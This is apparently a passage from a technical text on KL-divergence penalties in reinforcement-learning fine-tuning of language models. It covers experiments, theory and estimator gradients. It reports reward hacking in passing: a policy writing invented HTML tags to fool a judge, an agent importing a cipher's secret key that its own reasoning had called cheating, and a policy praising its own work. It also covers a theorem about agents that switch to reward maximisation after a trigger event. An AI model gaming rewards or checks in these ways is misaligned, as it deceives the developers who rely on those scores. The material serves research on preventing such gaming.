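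There is also newer evidence that the penalty can do more. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared it with no regularisation and with two alternatives, using Qwen 2.5 policies of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Reference resets keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Gradient regularisation drops the KL penalty and penalises the size of the gradient instead.

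On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the reward came from a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final answers against reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the reward came either from a rule that checked the answer or from a small language model that was given the correct solution and scored the answer from 1 to 5. Both GSM8K versions added a reward for correct formatting. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K, in per cent.

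| Task and reward | Policy size | Before RL | No regularisation | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
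| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |

The researchers applied early stopping to every AlpacaFarm run, based on its win rate during training. The penalised runs still beat the unpenalised ones by 4 to 9 points, which suggests that the penalty is more than a form of early stopping. The comparison somewhat favours the penalised runs, because they benefited from a search over β. Another likely reason for the disagreement is PPO's clipping, which remained active in Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs. They note that clipping slowed the growth of the KL and seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the explicit penalty did. Ackermann and colleagues took one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect and nothing constrained the policy in their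 unpenalised runs.

In the GSM8K rows, the penalty's effect depended heavily on the reward. With the rule, the penalty made no real difference to the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's score by 8 points. With the judge, the unpenalised 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, while the penalised one reached 55.5%. The researchers examined an unpenalised policy's output and found many brackets and invented HTML tags that earned high scores from the judge. They did not tune β on these tasks, and the larger policy had a single run per setting, so the size of the differences is uncertain, though the fall to 1.9% is unlikely to be due to chance.

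A KL penalty may still be useful when the reward comes from a rule that the model can't fool. In the TMax project, which trains models to work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe, though it also lowered the reward.

### Resetting the reference

Resets look as if they should defeat the purpose of the penalty, since the policy no longer has a fixed point to stay near. Ackermann and colleagues work out how much restraint is left. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the first stage ends at

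π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

The second stage uses π₁ as its reference, so it ends at

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β)

Each further stage adds another r/β to the exponent. After i stages the optimum is π_ref · exp( r / (β/i) ), up to normalisation, which is the optimum for a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. In the three-answer example from the previous section, one stage at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. A second stage multiplies these by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52 after normalisation, matching the β = 0.5 row of that section's table. Ten resets at β = 1 would give eleven stages and an effective coefficient of 0.09. The same arithmetic applies when the reference moves by accident.

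Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference policy can work better than keeping it fixed and tuning β, although the reasoning above implies that resets should offer nothing that a smaller β does not. They tested this on Reddit summaries, with a reset every 200 gradient steps and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 68.5% to 76.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smallest Qwen. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen did not benefit (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them).

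They also tested whether resetting the reference helps only because it lowers the effective β. No fixed β matched the resets, and neither did a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i at stage i, although it beat a constant β. In another comparison, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and one without at β = 0.06 reached similar proxy rewards at the step count the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score. So the equivalence describes the optimum for the proxy reward fairly well, but two policies with similar proxy rewards can differ a lot in quality.

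The proposed explanation is that resets lead training into flatter regions of the reward. If true quality changes gradually but a tiny change to an answer causes a big jump in its score, most of that jump must be an error in the reward model. A policy that favors such high-scoring answers is exploiting the error. Within each stage, the gradient first rose sharply and later shrank, and the reward model's errors on the policy's current answers shrank with it. Long stages help because much of this improvement comes after the reward has stopped rising.

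Gradient regularisation steers training towards flat regions directly. It maximises the expected reward minus γ times the squared length of the gradient, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The software computes the gradient, moves the weights a small distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same samples, and uses the difference to correct the update. In one experiment, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the samples.

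The method had the best score in every row of the table, but the evidence is still thin. The results come from its inventors, Ackermann and colleagues, on models of at most 3 billion parameters. In one of three repetitions of the 1.5-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm experiment, resets did better (42.4% against 40.2%). The proof assumes continuous actions, but tokens are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward could have a flat but wrong region, which their method might lead the policy into. A KL penalty would still penalize distance from the reference there.

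### Rare but enormous reward errors

A KL penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach arbitrarily high expected reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, the policy may be no better than the reference in true quality.

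Suppose a completion from the reference policy has a reward above t with probability 1/t². The chance of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a million. A policy that raises this to one in a hundred gains at least 10 points of expected reward, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001), or 0.09 nats. A policy that instead produces rewards above 100,000 once in 10,000 completions gains the same 10 points with a divergence of only about 0.001 nats. With a light tail, where the probability is e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases. The formula for the optimal policy also fails when the tail is heavy, because its normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference, which is then infinite for every β.

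If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality under the optimal policy grows without bound as β shrinks to zero. Taken literally, this would make the weakest penalty the best one. But this conflicts with the peak that Gao and colleagues measured, so at least one assumption must fail in practice. Kwa and colleagues say it is likely independence.

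They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On text from a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. On random tokens, the smaller model also looked light-tailed, while the results for the larger one were ambiguous. They then ran an automated search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The penalty works very well against this kind of exploit, because the best sequence was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would incur a KL of 13.35 nats for a reward gain of less than 0.03.

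The danger therefore seems remote for current reward models. A bounded reward, such as any check that returns 0 or 1, removes it altogether. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with a low KL exist, not that training will find them. A policy can't learn from a one-in-a-million completion that it never samples. The objection matters more for rewards without a natural limit, such as money earned or items sold, especially if a controller holds the KL at a fixed target. In that case, Kwa and colleagues expect the policy to use all of its allowed KL on exploits while ordinary quality declines.

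### A reference that only imitates

Developers may trust the people whose text the reference learned from, but the penalty measures distance from the reference, which only approximates those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that closeness to the reference does not guarantee closeness to the people. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the reference gives it a probability of 1% and the policy matches the reference. The KL from the policy to the reference is then zero, while the KL from the policy to the person is infinite.

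The paper's main theorem shows that the problem is worse than this. It considers an ideal reference that predicts human actions by averaging over all computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Any program that predicts people well can be modified to switch to a reward-maximising strategy as soon as some event E occurs. If E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them, and the modified program has less weight only because it is longer. An agent can therefore wait for E and then do what the modified program does, with a total KL divergence of about one bit for each extra bit of code.

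If the switch takes 100 extra bits of code, the total KL is about 69 nats, however long the agent keeps acting afterwards. More training data barely helps. As more simple events appear in the data, the next unprecedented one takes more code to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this code grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To prevent near-maximal reward, a developer would need a tight limit on the agent's KL over its whole lifetime, and could hardly ever loosen it.

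It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real language models. Nobody can compute the ideal predictor, and an assistant that writes one answer and stops has little opportunity to wait for a special event. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a policy with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, a base model trained only to predict text. They found that the base model did not readily rule out simple behaviours and that the policy exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. This supports the first half of the argument, that a predictor allows for things its human sources wouldn't do. The theorem also requires that a simple strategy be enough to get near-maximal reward, and the experiment is not evidence for that.

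"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" does not recommend removing the penalty, and argues that other measures, such as total variation distance, would restrain an agent much less. It proposes changing the reference to an imitator that asks for human help when it is unsure, so that the imitator no longer has to give some probability to everything it can't exclude. The ideal version of this imitator is impossible to compute, and the paper had no approximation to test.

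### The reward stays wrong

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a KL penalty limits how hard the policy optimises a flawed reward but does not correct the reward, and that it holds back good changes along with bad ones.

If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one higher, the formula for the optimal policy makes the worse answer more likely at every β. If the reference policy would rarely produce the worse answer, the penalty can outweigh the scoring error. The penalty can therefore protect against strange answers that score too highly, but not against normal-looking ones.

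Wang and colleagues change the reward instead. They take every set of rewards for a prompt's possible answers that lies within a total distance δ of the learned rewards. For each set, they compute the policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for those rewards, and they train the policy to minimize the largest regret. In the worst case, the whole δ goes to one answer that has a high learned reward but little probability under the policy. Training therefore adds a bonus that keeps the policy from dropping good alternatives too soon.

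In their benchmark, the gold score peaked at 1.43 with this method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO, and 0.79 with a method that guards against the worst-case reward itself. Comparing peaks is useful only if someone can stop each run at its best point, so the figures are little evidence of how the methods behave when nobody does. The dynamic form of the first method also still needs the reference policy, because it uses the KL to set the size of δ. A developer who isn't sure of the reward correction has reason to limit the distance from the reference as well, and the two are compatible.

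### Forgetting earlier skills

Developers also hope that a policy close to its starting point will keep the skills it had there. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that, for the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning lost less performance on old ones. The loss depended closely on the KL between the starting model and the trained one (R² = 0.96), and on a toy task with handwritten digits, the same curve related KL to forgetting for both methods.

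An experiment on a toy task tested whether forgetting depended on the KL from the starting model rather than on the training algorithm. It used supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers closest to the starting model, and the resulting model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning samples from the policy itself, so among the many ways to solve a task it tends to find one near where it started. This would happen even without a KL penalty.

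This result uses the forward KL, KL(starting model || trained model), while the penalty uses the reverse, KL(trained model || starting model). The finding is surprising because both are averaged over prompts from the new task and use no data from the tasks the model forgets. The direction matters because behaviour the policy no longer produces adds almost nothing to the reverse KL, as with policy B's hedged answers in the first section. A low logged penalty is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its earlier behaviour.

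The relationship may also be looser than 0.96 suggests. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured the same forward KL on 100 examples per evaluation set. They confirmed that GRPO changed the model less and caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across all their models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27. In some cases a model with a larger KL forgot less. None of these results isolates the effect of adding a penalty to reinforcement learning, so the evidence that the penalty protects old skills remains indirect.

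## Why some developers train without the penalty

Some developers deliberately set β to 0, mostly for tasks whose answers a program can check. Three open recipes for training reasoning models, Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and Dr. GRPO (a modified form of GRPO), made this choice popular in early 2025. Larger models followed in 2026. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on Z.ai's 744-billion-parameter model, describes removing the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

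Developers who choose zero usually document it and put other safeguards in place. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried a small penalty in *TMAX* before deciding against it, and they list a KL coefficient of 0.0 among their settings. Their code extends open-instruct, which normally uses 0.05, so they presumably changed the value deliberately. A zero in a configuration file is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice by itself, because at least one library uses zero as its default. The symbol β also doesn't always refer to the KL coefficient. In the loss formula for GLM-5, β is 2 and limits the mismatch between two pieces of software.

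Some developers now also omit the penalty because earlier work did. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses rule-based rewards with β = 0 and cites DAPO as one of the works it follows.

### A reward that is harder to fool

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the penalty on the grounds that the policy may exploit errors in a learned reward model. This justification no longer applies without a reward model. The developers of Dr. GRPO argued for dropping the KL term on this basis, since a rule that checks the final answer doesn't become less accurate when the policy's text becomes unusual. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) likewise says that exact checks in math and code are reliable and that the policy can't manipulate them directly.

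This argument is convincing for a math problem whose answer is a single known number, but less so for agents, because tests often check only part of their work. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the 14,601 terminal tasks in their original dataset. By its assessment, 76.4% had tests too weak to show that the agent had finished the job, another 10.9% exposed the answer or the tests, and only 7.7% had no problem. The researchers then repaired most of the tasks and dropped the rest of the faulty ones.

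Those figures are one model's judgment of how a policy could cheat without being penalized. The researchers lightly checked their trained model on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark and found two clear cases of cheating, both of which scored zero. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but imported the secret key from the cipher's code, after its reasoning had described this as cheating.

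A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't guarantee an exact check either. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, some of these rewards come from judge models.

### Room to move, and the cost of a second model

DAPO dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. Whether a penalty would hinder this training depends on β. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the reference solves a problem with probability p, the best policy needs to diverge from the reference by at most log(1/p) nats, as an earlier section explained.

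If the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy must diverge from it by at least 6.9 nats to solve the problem every time. At β = 0.05, the penalty for this is 0.35, which is less than the reward of 1. If the reference solves the problem once in a billion attempts, the minimum is 20.7 nats and the penalty is 1.04. The best policy at that β would solve the problem only about a third of the time. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.02 and the best policy would almost always solve it. So a coefficient that is normal for RLHF can block a rare new skill that a coefficient of 0.001 would hardly hinder.

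In real runs, the penalty also applies to changes that have nothing to do with correctness. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens and diverges from the reference policy by an average of 0.001 nats per token, the total is 50 nats. The penalty is then 2.5 at β = 0.05, more than the whole reward for success, and 0.05 at β = 0.001. Long outputs are therefore a good reason to use a much smaller β, but a weaker reason to remove the penalty.

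The reference model also takes up memory. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a model the size of GLM-5 needs about 1.5 terabytes, or nineteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. It has to process every sample once as well, but this takes less compute than generating the samples. In TMax, six machines generated samples for every two that trained on them. For a small model, the savings alone would rarely justify dropping a useful penalty.

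### The trade-off in TMax

In TMax, the researchers tried a penalty and rejected it. They trained Qwen 3.5 models to complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal, with rewards from each task's tests. Each training step used 8 tasks, with 32 attempts per task and up to 64 commands per attempt. Runs were planned for 500 steps but often collapsed after about 300. The instability grew once an attempt went beyond ten turns, and it did not appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five.

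Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, making 32 attempts per task instead of 8, and replacing GRPO with a method called DPPO all helped. A small KL penalty also made the collapses less severe, but overall reward was lower than in runs without it. The final recipe therefore keeps the other changes and sets β to 0.

The main text reports the KL result in a single sentence, without a coefficient or a reward curve. The result is good evidence that the trade-off exists, but another developer can't use it to estimate how much reward they would give up for a given amount of stability.

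Training without the penalty also makes sense partly because of how the researchers chose their final model. They evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one. If a run collapses at step 350, they can still use the checkpoint from step 300, so they gain little from a penalty that makes the collapse milder. The penalty may also lower the reward at every checkpoint. A developer who can't evaluate checkpoints this way, or who needs a longer run, might reasonably keep the penalty.

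The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 41.9% to 57.2% on Terminal-Bench Lite. It also improved on two benchmarks it hadn't trained for, from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software bugs to fix, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME math competition problems. Training at β = 0 clearly didn't ruin these related skills. But both benchmarks involve technical problem-solving, so they provide little evidence about how well the model converses or whether it refuses harmful requests.

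### Limits on distance from the rollout policy

Many recipes without a reference penalty still limit how far the policy moves from the rollout policy, which generates the training samples. Large training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. In asynchronous training, the rollout policy also lags behind the policy being trained. Lambert argues that for agents that take 20 or more turns, drift from the rollout policy has become the main cause of failure, ahead of drift from the starting model.

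Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the probability ratio that PPO clips is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the policy has moved less than 1% of its probability, but the ratio is 100 and clipping applies. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808, just inside the usual limit of 0.8, so clipping does nothing even though the policy has moved 19% of its probability.

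Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), estimates the divergence between the two distributions. The simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. According to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), the token loses its gradient only if the policy has already moved beyond the threshold and the update would push it further. With the threshold of 0.1 used in TMax, the rare token in the example would keep its gradient and the common one would lose it.

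| Method | What it compares | When a token loses its gradient |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | Policy and rollout policy | The ratio has passed 1 ± ε and the update would push it further |
| DPPO in TMax | Policy and rollout policy | The probability has changed by more than 0.1 and the update would push it further |
| IcePop in GLM-5's reasoning stage | The rollout policy's weights in the training software and in the generating software | The ratio is below 0.5 or above 2 |
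| Masking in GLM-5's agent stage | Policy and rollout policy | The ratio is outside a fixed interval around 1 |

Kimi's recipe uses an interval for the log-ratio, which Lambert says does the same job as DPPO and IcePop.

Like PPO's clipping, the newer methods don't prevent slow drift from the reference, because they limit change relative to the rollout policy, which moves too. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.05 under the reference, and training raises it by 0.1 from each rollout policy to the next. DPPO with a threshold of 0.1 never intervenes, and after nine rounds the probability is 0.95. The KL divergence from the reference at that position is then 2.65 nats.

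DPPO can let the policy drift faster than clipping does on rare tokens. When clipping limits the ratio to 1.2, a token needs about 26 batches to rise from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, while DPPO allows the same rise in one batch. Part of the argument for DPPO is that this may help the policy discover new ways of reasoning, but each use of a token that has risen this much adds 4.6 to the log-ratio against the reference.

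IcePop is even less of a substitute for the KL penalty. It compares the results two programs compute from the same weights, so if the programs agreed perfectly, its ratio would be 1 no matter how far the policy had moved from the reference.

Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B without the penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the verifier's reward rose, while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated. He considers this a healthy run. The software still logged the KL but did not use it in training.

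### Repairing forgotten skills afterwards

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training with β = 0 can lead to catastrophic forgetting. The GLM-5 developers train their model in separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. They note that each stage can damage what the model learned before, and they deal with lost skills at the end of training.

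In the final stage, the model writes answers to prompts from the earlier stages, and the saved checkpoints from those stages act as teachers. The advantage of each token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π(token)

This is the log-ratio with its sign reversed and the teacher in place of the reference. Tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the policy does have a positive advantage, so training makes them more probable. On average, the update reduces the reverse KL from the policy to the teacher. GLM-5 therefore learns to reason without a KL penalty and is then pulled strongly towards earlier checkpoints. This pull covers only the kinds of prompts in the final mixture, and it can't restore a skill that no teacher still has.

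### Recipes that keep the penalty

Some developers found that they needed a penalty even with rule-based rewards. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without one and that a β of just 0.0001 solved the problem. This is surprising, because at that coefficient a divergence of 100 nats costs only 0.01. One possible explanation lies in how GRPO works. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the penalty supplies the only gradient. A policy that has begun to fail every time would then get no correction without it. The researchers themselves suggest that the effect may be specific to visual-spatial problems. (The next section describes an asynchronous experiment in which a KL term also stabilised learning.)

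*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) uses verifiable rewards to make a model unlearn selected information, and keeps the KL penalty to discourage other changes. The reference is the original model, which still has the unwanted knowledge, so the penalty also discourages some of the intended change. A developer doing this needs a β low enough to permit the unlearning.

The case for keeping a penalty is stronger when the reward comes from a learned model or a judge. *REBEL* (2024) used a learned reward to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with a KL coefficient of 0.05 for PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE, the same value that open-instruct uses now. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) keeps GRPO's KL term in a method that scores each token by how predictable it is under a second model. A policy could score well on such a reward by writing predictable text that doesn't answer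 the question.

The GLM-5 developers acknowledge that reward models are easier to exploit than rules. In their general stage, they combine reward models with rules and with language models that write out their evaluations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a policy that raised its score from a judge by praising its own work. The developers responded by hiding the policy's reasoning from the judge and basing part of the reward on a rule. Measures like these correct the reward itself. Wang and colleagues train with a learned reward and rely on their own correction to it instead of an explicit KL penalty.

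These corrections help only with errors the developers anticipated. The penalty can limit the damage from errors they did not anticipate, as it did in the GSM8K runs by Ackermann and colleagues in which a language model judged the answers.

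## How the penalty is estimated and how it reaches the gradient

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible completion, which is too large to compute. Training software therefore estimates it from the completions it has already sampled. The software needs a formula that turns each sampled token into an estimate, and it can either subtract the result from the reward or add it to the loss. The choice of formula and where the result is applied determine how the penalty affects the policy. With one combination, the logged KL is correct but the penalty does not, on average, restrain the policy.

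### Three formulas for one quantity

The formulas all start from a sampled token's log-ratio between policy and reference, ℓ:

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ² / 2

k3 = ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1

The term e^(−ℓ) in k3 is the ratio π_ref / π. John Schulman popularised these formulas in a 2020 blog post. Summing the per-token estimates gives an estimate for the whole completion.

| Log-ratio ℓ | Policy's probability relative to the reference's | k1 | k2 | k3 |
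|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1/148 | −5 | 12.5 | 142.4 |
| −1 | 0.37 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0052 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 148 | 5 | 12.5 | 4.01 |

When the log-ratio between the policy and the reference is close to zero, k2 and k3 almost agree. Further from zero, k3 grows slowly for tokens the policy has made more likely and exponentially for tokens it has made less likely.

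Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. The exact reverse KL is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.193. If the policy samples "yes", k1 is 0.47, and if it samples "no", k1 is −0.92. Neither value is close to 0.193, but their average, weighted by how often the policy samples each token, equals the exact KL, so k1 is an unbiased estimator.

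Negative k1 estimates are expected, even though a KL divergence is never negative. They offset the positive estimates, so replacing them with zero would raise the average to 0.376, almost twice the true KL.

The k2 estimate is never negative and varies much less than k1, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 0.55. However, its mean is 0.172, so it is biased. The k3 estimate is 0.10 for "yes" and 0.58 for "no"; its mean is 0.193 and its standard deviation is 0.20. The added term, e^(−ℓ) − 1, averages zero over the policy's samples, so it doesn't change the mean, but it cancels part of the variation in ℓ.

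The low variance of k3 depends on the policy staying close to the reference, so k3 isn't always the best choice. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and measured a KL of 6.76 nats from the starting model on 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3. The k3 estimates also averaged only 6.28, which they attribute to numerical instability.

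The instability came from rare samples in which the tuned model wrote a negative review that was quite likely under the starting model, making π_ref / π enormous. Amini and colleagues computed this ratio for whole reviews, where it is the product of all the token ratios. Training code usually applies k3 to each token separately, which keeps the ratios smaller, but a single token with log(π / π_ref) = −5 still contributes about 142.

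### Averaging over the whole vocabulary

To sample a token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but the estimators above use only the probability of the sampled token. Amini and colleagues propose using all the probabilities to compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position of a sampled completion, then adding up the results. In the yes-or-no example, this gives 0.193 whichever token the policy samples.

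Statisticians call this step Rao-Blackwellisation. It replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known, here the text so far. Some randomness remains, because the sampled text determines the positions at which the software computes the KL. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased and never has higher variance than k1. It also can't be negative, because each term is an exact KL. In the film-review experiment its standard deviation was 0.11, about a third less than k1's.

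They also used it in training, with RLOO. Over five runs with each estimator, rewards and KLs varied much less with the new one than with the single-token estimate. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1, and picked the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The new estimator had produced 76% of these.

The extra arithmetic is small compared with running the model, but memory can be a problem. For a completion of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, each model produces 1.5 billion probabilities, or 3 gigabytes at two bytes each. Software can process the positions in chunks to use less memory, but most training code keeps only the sampled tokens' log-probabilities.

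### Two routes to the gradient

An accurate estimate of the KL does not guarantee a correct gradient. The expected estimate is a sum over outcomes, Σ π(y) · k(y), and the policy's weights affect it in two ways: they change how often each outcome occurs, and they change the value of k for a given outcome. The product rule gives one term for each, and since ∇π equals π · ∇log π, the result is:

∇E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log π ]

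When the software adds the estimate to the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term, because it treats the sampled text as fixed and ignores how the weights influenced the sampling. When the software subtracts the estimate from the reward, the policy gradient supplies only the second term, because the software treats k as a constant. Each placement therefore omits one term, which is harmless only if that term is zero or the other term happens to be right by itself.

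Most cases can be worked out from the fact that the average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is zero. This average equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always 1.

The gradient of k1, the log-ratio, is ∇log π, because the reference's log-probability is a constant. This averages to zero, so the first term vanishes and the second is the complete gradient of the reverse KL. Putting k1 in the reward is therefore correct, but putting it in the loss is useless. In the loss, the software computes the penalty, logs it accurately and adds it to the total, but the penalty's gradient does not depend on the reference policy and averages to zero.

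For a single token with advantage A, the loss is −A · log π + β · (log π − log π_ref), which equals −(A − β) · log π plus a constant. So putting k1 in the loss is the same as subtracting β from every advantage.

Differentiating k2 gives ℓ · ∇log π, the same term that k1 in the reward contributes for that token. So k2 in the loss has the right gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the KL.

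Differentiating k3 gives (1 − π_ref/π) · ∇log π. The first term, ∇log π, averages to zero over the policy's samples. In the second, the factor π_ref/π turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference's, which leaves the gradient of KL(reference || policy), the forward KL. Tang and Munos, who call this direction the reverse KL, describe the restraint on the policy as incidental because it comes entirely from the term that Schulman added to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by 0.5 would halve the restraint, but k3 would still be an unbiased estimate of the KL.

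The table applies all six combinations to the yes-or-no example. The gradients are with respect to a single weight, the difference between the two tokens' raw outputs. Increasing this weight makes "yes" more likely. The exact gradient of the reverse KL is 0.222. Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so when the gradient is positive, training lowers the weight and moves the policy back towards the reference.

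| Estimator | Average value (true KL 0.193) | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| k3 | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

With k2 or k3 in the reward, the penalty's gradient has the wrong sign and pushes the policy further from the reference. The policy already uses "no" less often than the reference does, but k3 gives "no" a penalty of 0.58 and "yes" only 0.10, so the policy gradient makes "no" rarer still. With k1, the penalty for "no" is negative, so it adds to the reward for the token that the policy underuses.

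The sign is sometimes right. If the reference gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the policy gives it 0.6, k3 in the reward pulls the policy weakly toward the reference. But reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy on fewer outputs, and in this example the sign is wrong when the policy moves in that direction.

In the last row, the gradients from the two placements of k3 also add up to the exact gradient, −0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222. Using the same unbiased estimate in both the reward and the loss gives the full gradient formula.

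### How k3 in the loss differs from the intended penalty

GRPO's standard form puts k3 in the loss, so many developers use k3 this way. Its gradient coefficient is 1 − e^(−ℓ), which is close to k2's coefficient of ℓ when the two policies are similar. At a log-ratio of 0.1, k3's coefficient is 0.095 and k2's is 0.1. At a log-ratio of 5, they are 0.99 and 5. Making the token another 148 times as likely would raise the log-ratio to 10, which would double k2's coefficient and barely change k3's.

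k3 overcorrects when the policy gives a token much less probability than the reference does. At a log-ratio of −5, its coefficient is −147, compared with −5 for k2. Suppose the reference gives "yes" and "no" equal probability and the policy has reached 0.999 for "yes". k3's coefficient is about 0.5 when the policy samples "yes" and −499 when it samples "no", which happens once in a thousand samples. The average pull is strong, but it comes almost entirely from the "no" samples, and most batches with 8 or 16 completions per prompt won't contain one.

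In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to developers mistakenly choosing k3 because it estimates the value of the KL well, when training uses only its gradient. They recommend k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, and prove that the two have the same expected gradient when the samples come from the current policy. By their analysis, k3 in the loss is a first-order approximation of these, accurate only when the policy is near the reference. They acknowledge that k3's weaker pull on tokens the policy has come to favour could suit a developer who wants a mild restraint late in training.

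Liu and colleagues also suggest a coefficient of π − π_ref, which was used to train MiniMax-01, for developers who care most about stability. It always lies between −1 and 1, so no single sample can cause a jolt like the one above. It comes from the squared difference between the two policies' probabilities rather than from a KL divergence, so the formula for the optimal policy in the second section does not apply.

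### What token-level losses leave out

Choosing one token changes which tokens come later. Suppose an answer begins with a token whose log-ratio is 0.1, and this opening leads the policy into text that diverges from the reference by another 3 nats. The opening is responsible for 3.1 nats of divergence. In the full gradient, the coefficient for each token is the sum of its own log-ratio and all the later ones:

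Σ_t ( ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T ) · ∇log π(y_t)

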